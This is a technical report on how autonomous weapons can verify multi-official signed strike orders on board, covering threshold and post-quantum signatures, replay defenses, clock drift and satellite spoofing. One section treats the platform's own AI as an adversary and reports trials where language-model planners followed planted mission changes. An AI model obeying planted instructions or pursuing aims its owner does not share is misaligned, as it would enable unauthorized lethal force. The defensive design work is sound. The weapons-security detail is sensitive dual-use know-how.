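# Onboard Verification of Signed Orders in Autonomous Weapons: Resisting Capture, Tampering and the Platform's Own AI

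## The onboard order check and who might defeat it

An onboard order check keeps an uncrewed weapon from arming until the weapon's electronics have confirmed a digitally signed order. The idea has a precedent in Minuteman nuclear missile launch centers, where two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code from a safe that neither can open alone, and then each turns a key. A drone or uncrewed boat has no crew to make the comparison, so its onboard hardware and software must do it, and an enemy may capture both.

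Suppose a drone on its way to a target receives a radio order to strike a bridge within the next two hours. Five officials can approve such strikes, the owner's rules require three of them to agree, and three have signed. Jamming then cuts the link, so the drone can no longer check with headquarters whether the order is genuine or has since been withdrawn. It must determine whether to arm using only what is already on board: the bytes of the order, a stored key, some record of time or of earlier orders, and an estimate of its own position.

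### Keys, signatures and thresholds

Digital signatures use a pair of large numbers called keys, one private and one public. The owner of the private key runs a signing algorithm on a message to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can run a second algorithm to check whether the signature is valid for that message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. Cryptographers require that an attacker who has collected genuine signatures on messages of his own choosing still be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one. A weapon stores the public key as its verification key, and a captor who reads it out of memory does not gain the ability to sign orders.

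Not every authentication scheme has that last property. If the sender and receiver authenticate orders with a shared secret, whoever extracts it from the weapon can issue orders to that weapon. A Charles Stark Draper Laboratory patent, *Cryptographic System for Secure Command and Control of Remotely Controlled Devices* (Weinstein, Zagami and Weader, 2021), describes a guided munition that uses shared secrets, and limits the damage by giving each munition keys that serve for a single mission.

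To require three officials out of five, the owner splits the private key so that nobody has the whole of it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. Call the private key *s*. A dealer picks a random parabola

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²,

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime, and gives official number *i* the value *f*(*i*). Three points fix a parabola, so any three officials between them determine *f*(0), which is *s*. Two points fit a parabola through every possible value of *s*, so two officials who pool their shares learn nothing about it. For a general threshold *t*, the curve is a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

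With a threshold signature, the officials can sign without rebuilding *s*. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify one such protocol in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. In the first round, each signer publishes one-time random commitments. In the second, each signer computes a piece of the signature from the message, everyone's commitments and their own key share. A coordinator then combines the pieces. The result verifies exactly as if one person had signed with *s*. Two versions of FROST produce signatures that pass the ordinary check for Ed25519 or Ed448, two existing signature formats.

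The US standards institute NIST is now collecting threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) also requires that a threshold scheme's output be usable wherever the ordinary scheme's output would be, so the weapon can use an existing signature checker. NIST lists 60 preview write-ups from three rounds of talks, the last in October 2026, but full submissions are still to come, so the software on the officials' side is some way from an official standard.

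The platform receives one signature and tests it against one verification key, however many people approved the order. This keeps the onboard part small, but the platform cannot check how many approved. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) compares several ways of turning group approval into a signature. In one, a threshold protocol, no party can sign alone. In another, a hardened device stores the complete key and signs once enough people have approved, so anyone who breaks into the device can sign alone. Both produce an ordinary signature, so the platform cannot tell which method was used.

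Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026) point out in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* that an organization can give its more important members extra shares. If one official holds two shares, two people can meet a "three of five" threshold. For the weapon itself to count signers, its owner has to send three separate signatures and store five verification keys on board.

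### The order and the five steps

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives a detailed format for signed orders to civilian robots, such as hospital delivery robots. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the actions it may take, the objects it may handle, the regions it may enter, numerical limits, an expiry time and a number that no other mission uses. A strike order needs at least the following fields, shown here with made-up values for the bridge.

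| Field | Example | Misuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Platform or group | Drone 0417 | Someone forwards the order to a different weapon |
| Action | Arm and strike, one warhead | Permission to observe becomes permission to fire |
| Area | Within 300 meters of the bridge | The strike lands somewhere nobody approved |
| Time window | 14:00 to 16:00 today | The weapon acts after the situation has changed |
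| Serial number | 88213 | Replay: someone sends the same genuine order again |

The officials sign all the fields together. In practice they sign a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the order and a tag that marks the message as an order of this type. The tag prevents anyone from passing off a signature from another system as approval for a strike. The encoding has to be strict, so that each order corresponds to exactly one string of bytes. A plain English sentence can accompany the order for human readers, but it plays no part in the check.

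The onboard gate first parses the order, splitting the incoming bytes into fields and signature and rejecting anything that does not fit the format. Anyone with a transmitter can send data to the parser, so a programming error there is more dangerous than one in a later step. The gate then verifies the signature against the stored key. Next it checks freshness by comparing the order's time window with a clock and its serial number with a record of orders already used. The gate also checks scope: the order must name this platform and permit the action the flight software has requested, and the target must lie inside the order's area.

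Release is the last step and happens only if every test has passed. The weapon stays safe if any test fails or if no order arrives. Chepuri and Srivastava's procedure records the order as used before it reports acceptance. That sequence matters because a weapon that armed first and recorded the order afterward could lose power in between and later accept the same order again.

Even a perfect check is limited by its inputs. The robot in *AuthGuard-R* may register its location as Room 101 while it is in Room 103, and the gate will then approve the right action in the wrong place. A drone with a false satellite position has the same problem. If three officials sign an unlawful or mistaken order, the signature will still verify, because the check does not cover the order's merits.

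### The gate and its parts

The authorization gate is the onboard component that performs these steps and blocks the weapon function until they succeed. It depends on four things.

The onboard check needs storage for the verification key. The key can be public, but nobody must be able to overwrite it, since an attacker who installs their own key can sign their own orders. The check also needs a processor that runs every step as written. It needs a clock or a monotonic counter (a stored number that can only go up), because otherwise someone could restore the memory to last week's state and the check would accept last week's orders. Finally, it needs a switch placed so that the weapon cannot fire without it. If the check only sends an "approved" message to a flight computer that can set off the warhead on its own, an attacker who controls that computer does not need a signature.

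A bypass gets the weapon to work without a valid order by removing, replacing or wiring around the gate. The difference between bypass and forgery matters throughout this subject. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorized action past their gate is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two orders with the same hash, both of which are negligible. But they assume that the gate works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it or its records, and they exclude physical key extraction and malicious operators. Those exclusions are reasonable for a hospital delivery robot, but less so for weapons, which can be captured, stolen and resold.

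### Five adversaries

A remote forger has a radio, good computers and perhaps a recording of every order ever sent, but no physical access to the platform. He may also have stolen the key shares of one or two officials. He can try to forge a signature, replay an old order or redirect a genuine one to another drone. The signature scheme and the order fields provide nearly all the defense against him, as long as he holds fewer key shares than the threshold needed to sign an order.

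An enemy who captures one platform might also defeat the check. If a drone comes down largely intact, the captor gets its gate, its verification key and all of its wiring, and can study them in a laboratory for months. He normally lacks the documentation and a second copy to practice on. Designers of small munitions already plan for capture. Weinstein and colleagues argue against fitting such weapons with the most tightly controlled US encryption devices, partly because an adversary could recover the device from a round that fails to explode.

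A faction of the owner's own forces is in a much stronger position. It may hold thousands of platforms in their depots, along with the maintenance tools, manuals, spare parts and technicians who know the system. It can ruin fifty drones while learning how to bypass the gate, then use the method on the rest. It lacks only enough key shares to sign a valid order. (With three of the five, it could sign one, and the check could not stop it.) A rule that several officials must sign exists largely to restrain people who have the weapons but not the authority to use them, so a gate that stops only outsiders fails at much of its purpose.

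A dishonest supplier can plant a weakness before the owner takes delivery. It knows the design, and it may write the gate's software, load the verification key or make the chips. Any weakness it plants is present in every unit, and the supplier can exploit it without key shares or a captured drone, or sell the knowledge to others.

The remaining adversary is the onboard AI, or whatever someone has put in its place. This software flies the drone, picks out targets and requests permission from the gate. It can't physically tamper with the hardware and holds no key shares, but it controls much of what reaches the gate, and it may run on a computer next to the gate's or even on the same one. It could request an unauthorized strike because planted text or false sensor data misled it, because training left it with aims its owner does not share, or because an attacker loaded a different model. Replacing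 the AI is already routine. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which the YFQ-44A Fury, a US uncrewed combat aircraft, switched between two companies' autonomy software in flight.

*AuthGuard-R* assumes that the adversary fully controls the AI planner. In 240 trials with two language models as planners, the models followed a planted change of mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. These tests were preliminary and used no robot or simulator, and the attacks came through the model without targeting the gate itself. The results support keeping authority outside the model, but they provide little evidence about a model that can access the gate's memory.

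### What exists today

Nuclear weapons have coded locks called permissive action links. A limited search of research papers found no fielded conventional weapon system that verifies a multi-party signature on board. This is weak evidence that none exists, because armed forces rarely publish how their weapons authenticate orders.

Publicly documented rules and designs mostly protect the link between one controller and one weapon. A 2011 US Department of Defense instruction, quoted by Weinstein and colleagues, requires encryption certified by the National Security Agency on the control links of armed uncrewed aircraft. In their own design, the control station loads keys into the munition before launch and can hand control to a forward observer, a soldier nearer the target, who can then redirect the munition alone. In *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo,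 Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) give commanders, ground stations and vehicles digital certificates with ranked privileges. These certificates determine who may control a vehicle, but not how many people must agree before it fires.

The newest US combat drones rely on a supervising operator. According to the Lieber Institute, the AI in both of the Fury drone's software packages proposes actions but does not authorize lethal force by itself. The institute's account covers flight tests, interfaces and safety monitors, but does not mention an onboard cryptographic check of the operator's approval.

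Proposals for something stricter go back at least to *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), which called for lethal autonomous weapons to have a safety switch that works with a coded key. The key's segments included the weapon's identification number and name. The paper listed tampering with the switch or deceiving it as ways to cause an unwanted weapons release.

The closest current proposal is *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), from a group that works mainly on law. It describes an architecture in which a commander can mark certain kinds of attack as needing joint approval. Each designated officer's separately administered system then contributes a share of a credential, and the platform can use force only when the number of shares reaches a threshold. While the link is down, a dedicated chip in the platform enforces limits on area, period and target type, and the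 platform's authority to act lapses at those limits. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue aircraft, and the group has left lethal weapons to a later paper.

Wright and colleagues have implemented the signatures, though for unarmed drones. They designed their scheme for uses such as letting several ground controllers jointly sign instructions to a search-and-rescue swarm, and tested it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The drones store secret data for checking signatures instead of a public verification key, so captured drones do help a forger. The security model assumes that no more than half of the drones are captured.

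## Verifying threshold signatures on small processors, before and after quantum computers

To verify a FROST signature, the drone's gate tests one equation:

*g*ᶻ = *R* · *P*ᵉ

The drone already stores *g*, a fixed public starting value, and *P*, the verification key. It receives the signature, *R* and *z*, by radio. The drone computes *e* by hashing *R*, *P* and the order, so a changed order gives a different *e* and the two sides of the verification equation no longer match. *g*, *P* and *R* are points on an elliptic curve. Raising *g* to a power is quick there, but recovering the power from the result, known as the discrete logarithm problem, has long looked impractical.

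*P* equals *g*ˢ, where *s* is the private key. Someone who held all of *s* would produce a Schnorr signature by picking a one-time random number *k*, setting *R* = *g*ᵏ, and computing *z* = *k* + *e*·*s*. The equation then holds because *g*ᵏ⁺ᵉˢ equals *g*ᵏ · (*g*ˢ)ᵉ.

Now let officials 1, 2 and 3 sign with their points on the parabola. For these three points, *s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). Each official sends one piece:

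*z*₁ = *k*₁ + 3*e*·*f*(1)
*z*₂ = *k*₂ − 3*e*·*f*(2)
*z*₃ = *k*₃ + *e*·*f*(3)

The pieces add up to (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃) + *e*·*s*, which has the same form as a single person's *z*. FROST itself gives each signer two random numbers and adds a factor that ties every piece to one message and one set of signers, so nobody can mix pieces from different sessions. All of this happens before the signature reaches the drone, so the drone does the same amount of computation to check it whether one official signed or a hundred did.

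In the BLS signature scheme, named for Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, each official raises *h*, a curve point computed from the order, to the power of their key share, and a coordinator combines the results into σ = *h*ˢ. The drone then checks whether pair(*g*, σ) = pair(*P*, *h*). "Pair" is a pairing, a function of two curve points that gives the same result whichever point carries the exponent *s*. The officials need only one round, so each can sign and go offline, but a pairing takes the drone far more computation than the curve arithmetic in a Schnorr check.

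Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Securely Scaling Autonomy*, tested FROST and BLS at Edinburgh Napier University for swarms of uncrewed aircraft. They ran five open-source libraries on a virtual Linux machine on an Intel i5 PC, with groups of 5 to 100 signers and thresholds of 33% and 66%. Verification time did not increase with group size, and BLS took longer to verify than FROST. With 100 signers, the Zcash Foundation's FROST library took 29 milliseconds to sign and the Bank of Italy's took 291. Because both libraries implement the same protocol, much of the speed depends on the programming.

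Generating a key jointly was much slower, taking about 24 seconds for 100 participants with the Zcash library. Having a trusted dealer hand out the shares made that step nearly 200 times faster. On a simulated network with long delays and 5% packet loss, FROST's performance fell by 76% for a group of 40 and BLS's by 10%, though the retry rules differed between programs and the team discarded two of its four network benchmarks. In these tests the aircraft signed for one another. Five officials approving a strike would rarely generate a key and would sign over better links, so for a weapon the constant verification time matters most. These tests do not establish how long verification takes on a drone's own processor.

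### Why the key has to outlast today's mathematics

FROST and BLS both fail if someone can compute the private key *s* from the public key *P*, which a large enough quantum computer could do. That would undo the main advantage of storing only a public key on the weapon, because a captor who read the key out of one drone could then sign orders for every drone that stores the same key.

Encrypted messages are already at risk from future quantum computers, because an adversary can record them now and decrypt them later. A forged order is useful only while some weapon still accepts the key, but a munition delivered in 2027 with a 30-year service life will still accept it in 2057, and it is hard to predict what quantum computers will be able to do by then.

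The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for cryptography in national security systems. The slide deck *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) lists weapon systems among them. CNSA 2.0 is the agency's current list of approved algorithms. For general signatures it allows only ML-DSA-87, the largest version of a standard that NIST finalized in 2024. For signing software and firmware it also allows LMS and XMSS, two schemes built only from hash functions. New acquisitions must resist quantum attack from January 1, 2027, all equipment should be able to do so by 2030, and every system should have switched completely by 2031. Some product lines may get their own dates. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026) reproduces an older schedule that gave constrained devices until 2033.

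The rules bind owners of national security systems and their vendors, and NSA (2024) says it does not seek to dictate algorithms to anyone else. Outside national security systems, a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

A partial switch to post-quantum signatures gives a weapon no protection. Stern notes that a network's encryption improves with each device that changes over, but a single identity with an old credential leaves the whole network open to impersonation. Likewise, a drone that accepts either an ML-DSA signature or an Ed25519 one is only as safe as Ed25519.

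### The findings of late 2026

On December 2, 2026, NSA told those owners and vendors to speed up. Besides the threat from quantum computers, it cited private reports from AI companies of discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding the methods. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat, but they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

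Neither the companies nor NSA has named the broken schemes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) quotes a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes EdDSA (the family of Ed25519 and Ed448), elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and pairing-based cryptography. It therefore covers BLS and the FROST versions described earlier. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

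Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, and the new list would look much the same without any attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so leaving out Ed25519 does not imply a judgment about it. Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, repeats a rumor that an *n*-bit curve gives *n*/3 bits of security instead of *n*/2. That would reduce a 256-bit curve's security from 128 bits to about 85 and the attacker's work by a factor of trillions. No public paper confirms any of this, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) leaves open whether FROST and BLS are affected.

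The dispute changes little for a weapon still being designed, since the quantum threat already rules out Ed25519 on its own. It matters more for anything already fielded with an Ed25519 key, because the owner may have far less time to replace the key than the quantum forecasts suggested.

ML-DSA relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which finding certain short vectors seems to be hard. On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its unreleased Claude models, that solves some related problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the running time grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected. The proofs are computer-checked.

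The quantum algorithm does not threaten ML-DSA at its present size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of 21 cryptographers, found that it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The attack gains most when designers enlarge each polynomial in the lattice, but ML-DSA reaches higher security levels by using more polynomials, each still with 256 terms. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the result breaks no lattice standard.

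Still, CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic says it has somewhat less long-run confidence in this kind of lattice. Two weeks of news is a weak basis for a 30-year forecast, but it is a reason not to build a weapon that can only ever use one scheme.

### What a post-quantum signature costs

Campbell describes jammed or remote military links that carry a few kilobits per second or less. If the order to strike the bridge travels over a radio link of 2,400 bits per second, a 64-byte Ed25519 signature takes 0.2 seconds to send, and a 4,627-byte ML-DSA-87 signature takes 15.4 seconds.

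| Scheme | Verification key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Time at 2,400 bits/s | Main work in one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 0.2 s | Two multiplications on a curve |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 2.2 s | One product of 512-term polynomials |
| LMS, 192-bit, height 20 | 48 | 1,140 | 3.8 s | About 3,400 hashes |
| XMSS, 192-bit, height 20 | 52 | 1,732 | 5.8 s | About 1,500 hashes |
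| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 15.4 s | An 8-by-7 matrix of 256-term polynomials |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 26.2 s | About 2,100 hashes |

The schemes in these rows differ in strength. FN-DSA-512 and SLH-DSA-128s are at NIST's lowest security level, and ML-DSA-87 is at the highest. At the highest level, an FN-DSA signature is 1,280 bytes, while one from the compact form of SLH-DSA is 29,792 bytes and takes 99 seconds to send by radio.

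The last column counts work rather than time because neither source timed a check on a drone's microcontroller. Rochford and colleagues used a PC, and Campbell drew his processing estimates from other people's benchmarks. If a 100 MHz microcontroller spends 3,000 clock cycles on each hash, an LMS check takes roughly a tenth of a second, while the radio transfer takes nearly four seconds. On a slow link, signature size will usually matter more than processor speed.

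Memory can be tight for ML-DSA-87. Its full matrix fills about 57 kilobytes if each number takes four bytes, which is more memory than some small microcontrollers have. But the verification key contains a short seed from which the chip can regenerate the matrix one polynomial at a time, at about a kilobyte each. The chip then mainly holds the key and the signature, about 7 kilobytes together, plus working space. The hash-based schemes need less memory because the chip can process the signature piece by piece as it arrives.

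Jamming is also more likely to disrupt long signatures. The harsher simulated network in the Edinburgh tests lost 5% of packets. If the radio sends 200 bytes per packet, an ML-DSA-87 signature fills 24 packets, and the chance that all of them arrive at the first attempt is 29%. An Ed25519 signature fits in one packet and gets through 95% of the time. Resending packets or adding error correction fixes this but uses more airtime. The problem doesn't arise if the crew loads the order by cable before takeoff.

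Campbell saves bandwidth on ground sensors by authenticating routine reports with a shared secret and keeping signatures for important ones. A shared secret would be a poor choice for strike orders, because an enemy who captured a drone could extract it.

FN-DSA looks attractive on size. Signing requires high-precision floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to run on small chips without leaking secrets through timing, but a weapon only verifies, so that difficulty falls on the officials' equipment. However, FN-DSA is still a draft standard and CNSA 2.0 does not include it. CNSA 2.0 also omits SLH-DSA, although Preuß Mattsson notes in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* that NSA deliberately keeps the list short and that omission does not mean the agency found a scheme weak.

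### Splitting a post-quantum key among officials

An ML-DSA check resembles the Schnorr equation. According to *TALUS* (2026), a threshold design, the verifier multiplies the public matrix by the response *z*, subtracts the challenge times the public key, rounds the result using correction bits, then hashes it and checks that the hash matches the challenge. ML-DSA also requires every number in *z* to be small, below 524,168 in absolute value for ML-DSA-87. Without this limit, anyone could forge a signature by solving ordinary linear equations.

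This rule makes the key hard to split. If officials 1, 2 and 4 sign, the parabola now gives official 1's share a weight of 8/3, which is the whole number 2,793,475 in ML-DSA's arithmetic modulo 8,380,417. Each official's piece is a random mask plus the challenge times the weighted share. A mask large enough to hide numbers that size would make *z* too big to pass the check, and with a small mask the piece would leak the share.

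ML-DSA signers must also discard some attempts and retry, because certain values of *z* would reveal information about the key. A single signer does this privately, averaging about four attempts per signature, but a group must do it together without showing each other the rejected values.

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reviews ways around the problem. A 2025 approach chooses shares whose weights stay small. It produces standard signatures, but in practice only for thresholds up to six. Another approach uses very large masks and works for any threshold, but its signatures are about 17 kilobytes, which take nearly a minute to send at 2,400 bits per second, and a standard verifier rejects them. The paper's own method also splits the random mask by Shamir's scheme, so that each piece has a large mask while the combined *z* stays small. *TALUS* is also designed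 to produce signatures that an unmodified verifier accepts.

A group of five officials, any three of whom can sign, fits within the limit of six. The drone can verify their signatures using a finished standard, but the officials would have to sign using research designs from the past two years. NIST is still waiting for full submissions to its call, so an owner who wants threshold ML-DSA today would be relying on new protocols that few people have tried to break. The available substitute is a hardened device that holds the whole key.

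Hash-based signatures are awkward to split for a different reason. The signer reveals selected values from long chains of hashes, and hash functions are designed to lack the algebraic structure that would let officials add their shares together. Officials could compute the hashes jointly under encryption, but one SLH-DSA-128s signature takes around two million of them.

Separate signatures avoid the problem. Three LMS signatures come to 3,420 bytes, less than one ML-DSA-87 signature, and five LMS keys take up only 240 bytes on the drone. The weapon would then count the signers itself. However, every LMS signature uses up a one-time key, and using a key twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Campbell warns against LMS on field devices that may lose track of used keys after a power failure, but considers it suitable for packages that staff sign at mission preparation with central records.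 Officials approving strikes could keep such records, although restoring a backup could still cause a key to be reused. According to PQShield's *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 and the Role of Quantum Safe Algorithms*, CNSA 2.0 permits single-tree versions of LMS. These also fix the number of signatures when the key is made, at about a million for a tree of height 20. A larger obstacle is that NSA approves LMS for software and firmware, which do not include strike orders.

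### Two signatures, and keys fixed in hardware

A hybrid check requires two valid signatures from schemes with different mathematical foundations. An attacker must then break both schemes, provided that the gate rejects any order with a missing or invalid signature. CIRG recommends such hybrids. Adding Ed25519 to ML-DSA-87 takes only 0.2 seconds of radio time and guards against a flaw in the newer scheme, but it adds no protection against a quantum computer and, after December 2026, perhaps not much against an ordinary one. Pairing ML-DSA-87 with LMS gives two defenses against quantum attack and takes 19 seconds.

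Both halves of a hybrid signature need the same approval rule. If three officials share the ML-DSA key but one officer holds the LMS key, a break of ML-DSA would let that officer authorize strikes alone. Hybrids also add code to the part of the gate that handles untrusted data. The NSA long discouraged them, and the exception Valsorda quotes from its December advisory covers key exchange, not signatures.

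Deciding what to make permanent is harder. A verification key in unalterable memory, such as a fuze might use, protects against an attacker installing his own key. But if the algorithm fails in year 12, the owner can't install a better key either, and must then replace the part on every weapon, retire the weapons or accept the risk. Otto reports that NSA, in its advisory, tells organizations to triage equipment they cannot patch.

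Stern advises making all new hardware at least upgradable to full quantum resistance, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at its root of trust, the fixed key and code from which a device checks everything else. For a weapon, that could mean a permanent LMS key that authorizes new order keys and new verification software. LMS suits this role because its security depends only on a hash function, NSA approves it for firmware, and the size of its signatures hardly matters when technicians install updates by cable. The chip also needs spare memory and processing power for a successor signature scheme whose size nobody knows yet.

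Upgradability adds a risk, because anyone who can sign an update can replace the order key and then sign orders. If three of five officials must approve a strike but two engineers can approve new firmware, the effective threshold is two. The update key needs at least as many independent holders as the order key, and the gate must not revert to a retired key or an older version of its software.

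## Rejecting old orders when the platform is out of contact

Orders go out of date much faster than keys or software do. Suppose that on Monday three officials sign an order for Drone 0417 to bomb a bridge, and an enemy radio operator records the transmission. The drone carries out the order and returns to base. On Friday it is flying a different mission with a new bomb while friendly troops cross the bridge. If the operator rebroadcasts Monday's order, the signatures will still be valid, and a drone that checks only signatures could bomb the troops.

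The signature is still valid because the order, the signature and the stored key have not changed since Monday. Encrypting the order would not help while the encryption key stayed the same, because the enemy can resend a message it cannot read.

### Five defenses

A serial number stops this replay. The gate keeps the highest number it has accepted in a monotonic counter, so after order 88213 it rejects anything numbered 88213 or lower. The counter takes a few bytes and needs no outside contact, but it catches a replay only if the platform has already accepted that order or a later one. If the enemy jams the drone's receiver on Monday while recording order 88213 nearby, the counter still reads 88212 on Friday and the recording passes as new. Strict numbering also blocks a valid order that arrives after a higher-numbered one. Random mission numbers avoid that problem, but Chepuri and Srivastava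 point out that the device then has to remember which missions it has already used.

An expiry time keeps a jammed order from being used after it lapses. If Monday's order expired at 16:00, the drone will reject it on Friday even if the order never got through on Monday. This check requires no contact and no memory of past orders, but it does require a clock that nobody can set back. An order can still be repeated before it expires. A drone carrying two bombs could receive the 14:00 order again at 15:00 and drop the second bomb, so the gate also needs a counter to reject repeats.

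With challenge and response, the platform transmits a random number and the officials sign an order that includes it. The platform rejects a recording of an old order because it contains an old number. The platform needs no clock and stores only the current number. But the link has to work in both directions while the officials are available to sign, and transmitting can reveal the platform's position. If the random number generator repeats a number, the old order containing that number becomes valid again. Weinstein and colleagues describe guided rounds with a one-way link, which cannot send a challenge. A technician could make the exchange by cable before launch. This would block recordings from earlier sorties but not from the current one.

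The Weinstein patent uses new keys for each mission, so messages recorded on one mission are useless on another. The munition is stored without operational keys, and the control station loads them at the launch site. The patent contrasts this with ordnance that has preloaded keys and becomes useless when the certificate they depend on expires. Missions last from a few minutes for a guided shell to about an hour for a small armed drone. Within a mission, messages carry a counter, and both ends can replace the key at set intervals with a hash of the old one. The keys can be stored in memory that is erased without power, so a dud loses them when its battery dies.

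That arrangement suits a shell better than a vessel at sea for a month, because a brief power failure would leave the vessel unable to accept any order. An owner could apply the same idea to public verification keys by loading a new one for each mission. Whoever runs the loading equipment could then choose whose orders the weapon accepts, unless the gate accepts only mission keys signed by a permanent key.

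An attacker can also send a recorded order to a different drone. Drone 0418 has never received order 88213, so its counter would let the order through. The platform name in the order blocks this without outside contact, provided that nobody can change the identity stored on the drone. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against using a name supplied by the network, which an attacker can rewrite, and suggest tying the name to a device certificate or secure element. This defense is weaker when an order is addressed to a group. If officials authorize "any drone in the flight" to make one strike, each of twelve drones can accept the order once, and all twelve may strike the bridge.

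### How far clocks drift

Most electronics keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. A common crystal is accurate to about 20 parts per million, so the clock can be off by about 1.7 seconds after a day and 10 minutes after a year. A temperature-compensated oscillator measures its own temperature and corrects for it. A chip-scale atomic clock corrects its crystal against a microwave frequency of cesium atoms.

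| Clock | Typical error (parts per million) | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz | 20 | 1.7 s | 52 s | 10.5 min |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | 2 | 0.17 s | 5.2 s | 63 s |
| Chip-scale atomic | 0.001 | 0.0001 s | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |

These figures assume a constant error, but crystals age, and an ordinary watch crystal in seawater at 4°C loses roughly another 15 parts per million. Atomic clocks age too, so the last figure could be a few tenths of a second in practice.

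Drift on this scale hardly matters for a two-hour strike window. Even after a year without correction, the owner can allow for an ordinary quartz clock's drift by closing the window ten minutes early. A quartz clock can also run for years on a coin cell. An atomic clock costs thousands of dollars and draws about a tenth of a watt, or roughly a kilowatt-hour a year, so it cannot run for years on a small battery inside a stored munition.

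A good clock is more useful for checking other sources of time. If its crystal can have drifted by at most 52 seconds since a technician set it, a satellite time signal that differs from the clock by an hour is false, and the gate can ignore it. The gate has to measure that limit from the last trusted setting, or an attacker could move the clock a long way in small steps.

### Time from satellites

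Navigation satellites broadcast the time as well as positioning data, and many drones set their clocks by that signal. Jamming it leaves the drone with only its own clock, which is accurate enough for days or months. Jamming is common. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for GPS backups, describes interference with Dutch aviation on November 9, 2026.

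Spoofing, which replaces the real signal with a false one, is more dangerous. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) covers a Georgia Tech study of where spoofing affects shipping. The best-known cases involve position, such as Iran's claim to have captured a US RQ-170 drone this way, but a spoofer can also change the time. Pearson's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024) reported that an airliner's clocks had jumped forward by years. The aircraft lost its encrypted communications and was grounded for weeks.

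Pen Test Partners, the security firm that publicized the case, explains in *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) why recovery is slow. Many receivers do not let their clocks move backward, so engineers had to reload the software on several systems. The same rule in a weapon would keep anyone from reviving an expired order by setting the clock back, but a single false signal dated 2040 would make every order look expired until a technician repaired the drone. An enemy could use such a signal to disable every drone in range. The drift limit also protects against this, because it rejects large jumps in either direction.

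Authenticated satellite signals are only of limited help. Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals, but they must keep a secret key on board. For civilian users, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025), only Europe's Galileo system offers open authentication, which became operational in July 2025. A Galileo satellite sends its navigation data with a short authentication tag and releases the key behind the tag later, typically after about 30 seconds. Once the key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data backdated to before its release. A receiver must therefore already know the time to within about 30 seconds to distinguish a live signal from a backdated one.

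Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested that assumption by attacking two commercial receivers. They first changed one receiver's clock by faking replies from internet time servers, and the other's through its host computer or its time-setting command. The second receiver then accepted recorded signals more than two days old. It also accepted wholly forged signals that placed it in the North Pacific in August 2023. The forgeries worked reliably only within 4 meters, though a stronger transmitter would reach farther.

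Wang and colleagues also calculate how long a receiver can safely go without a trusted correction by dividing the permitted error by the daily drift. With a permitted error of 30 seconds, a receiver can go 17 days on ordinary quartz and almost six months on the compensated oscillator in the table. A receiver with a poorer clock could use Galileo's slower tags, whose keys appear about five minutes later. A second service will authenticate the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* dates the first tests to December 2025, but users need files from the internet, which a platform out of contact cannot fetch.

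### Attacks on the stored record

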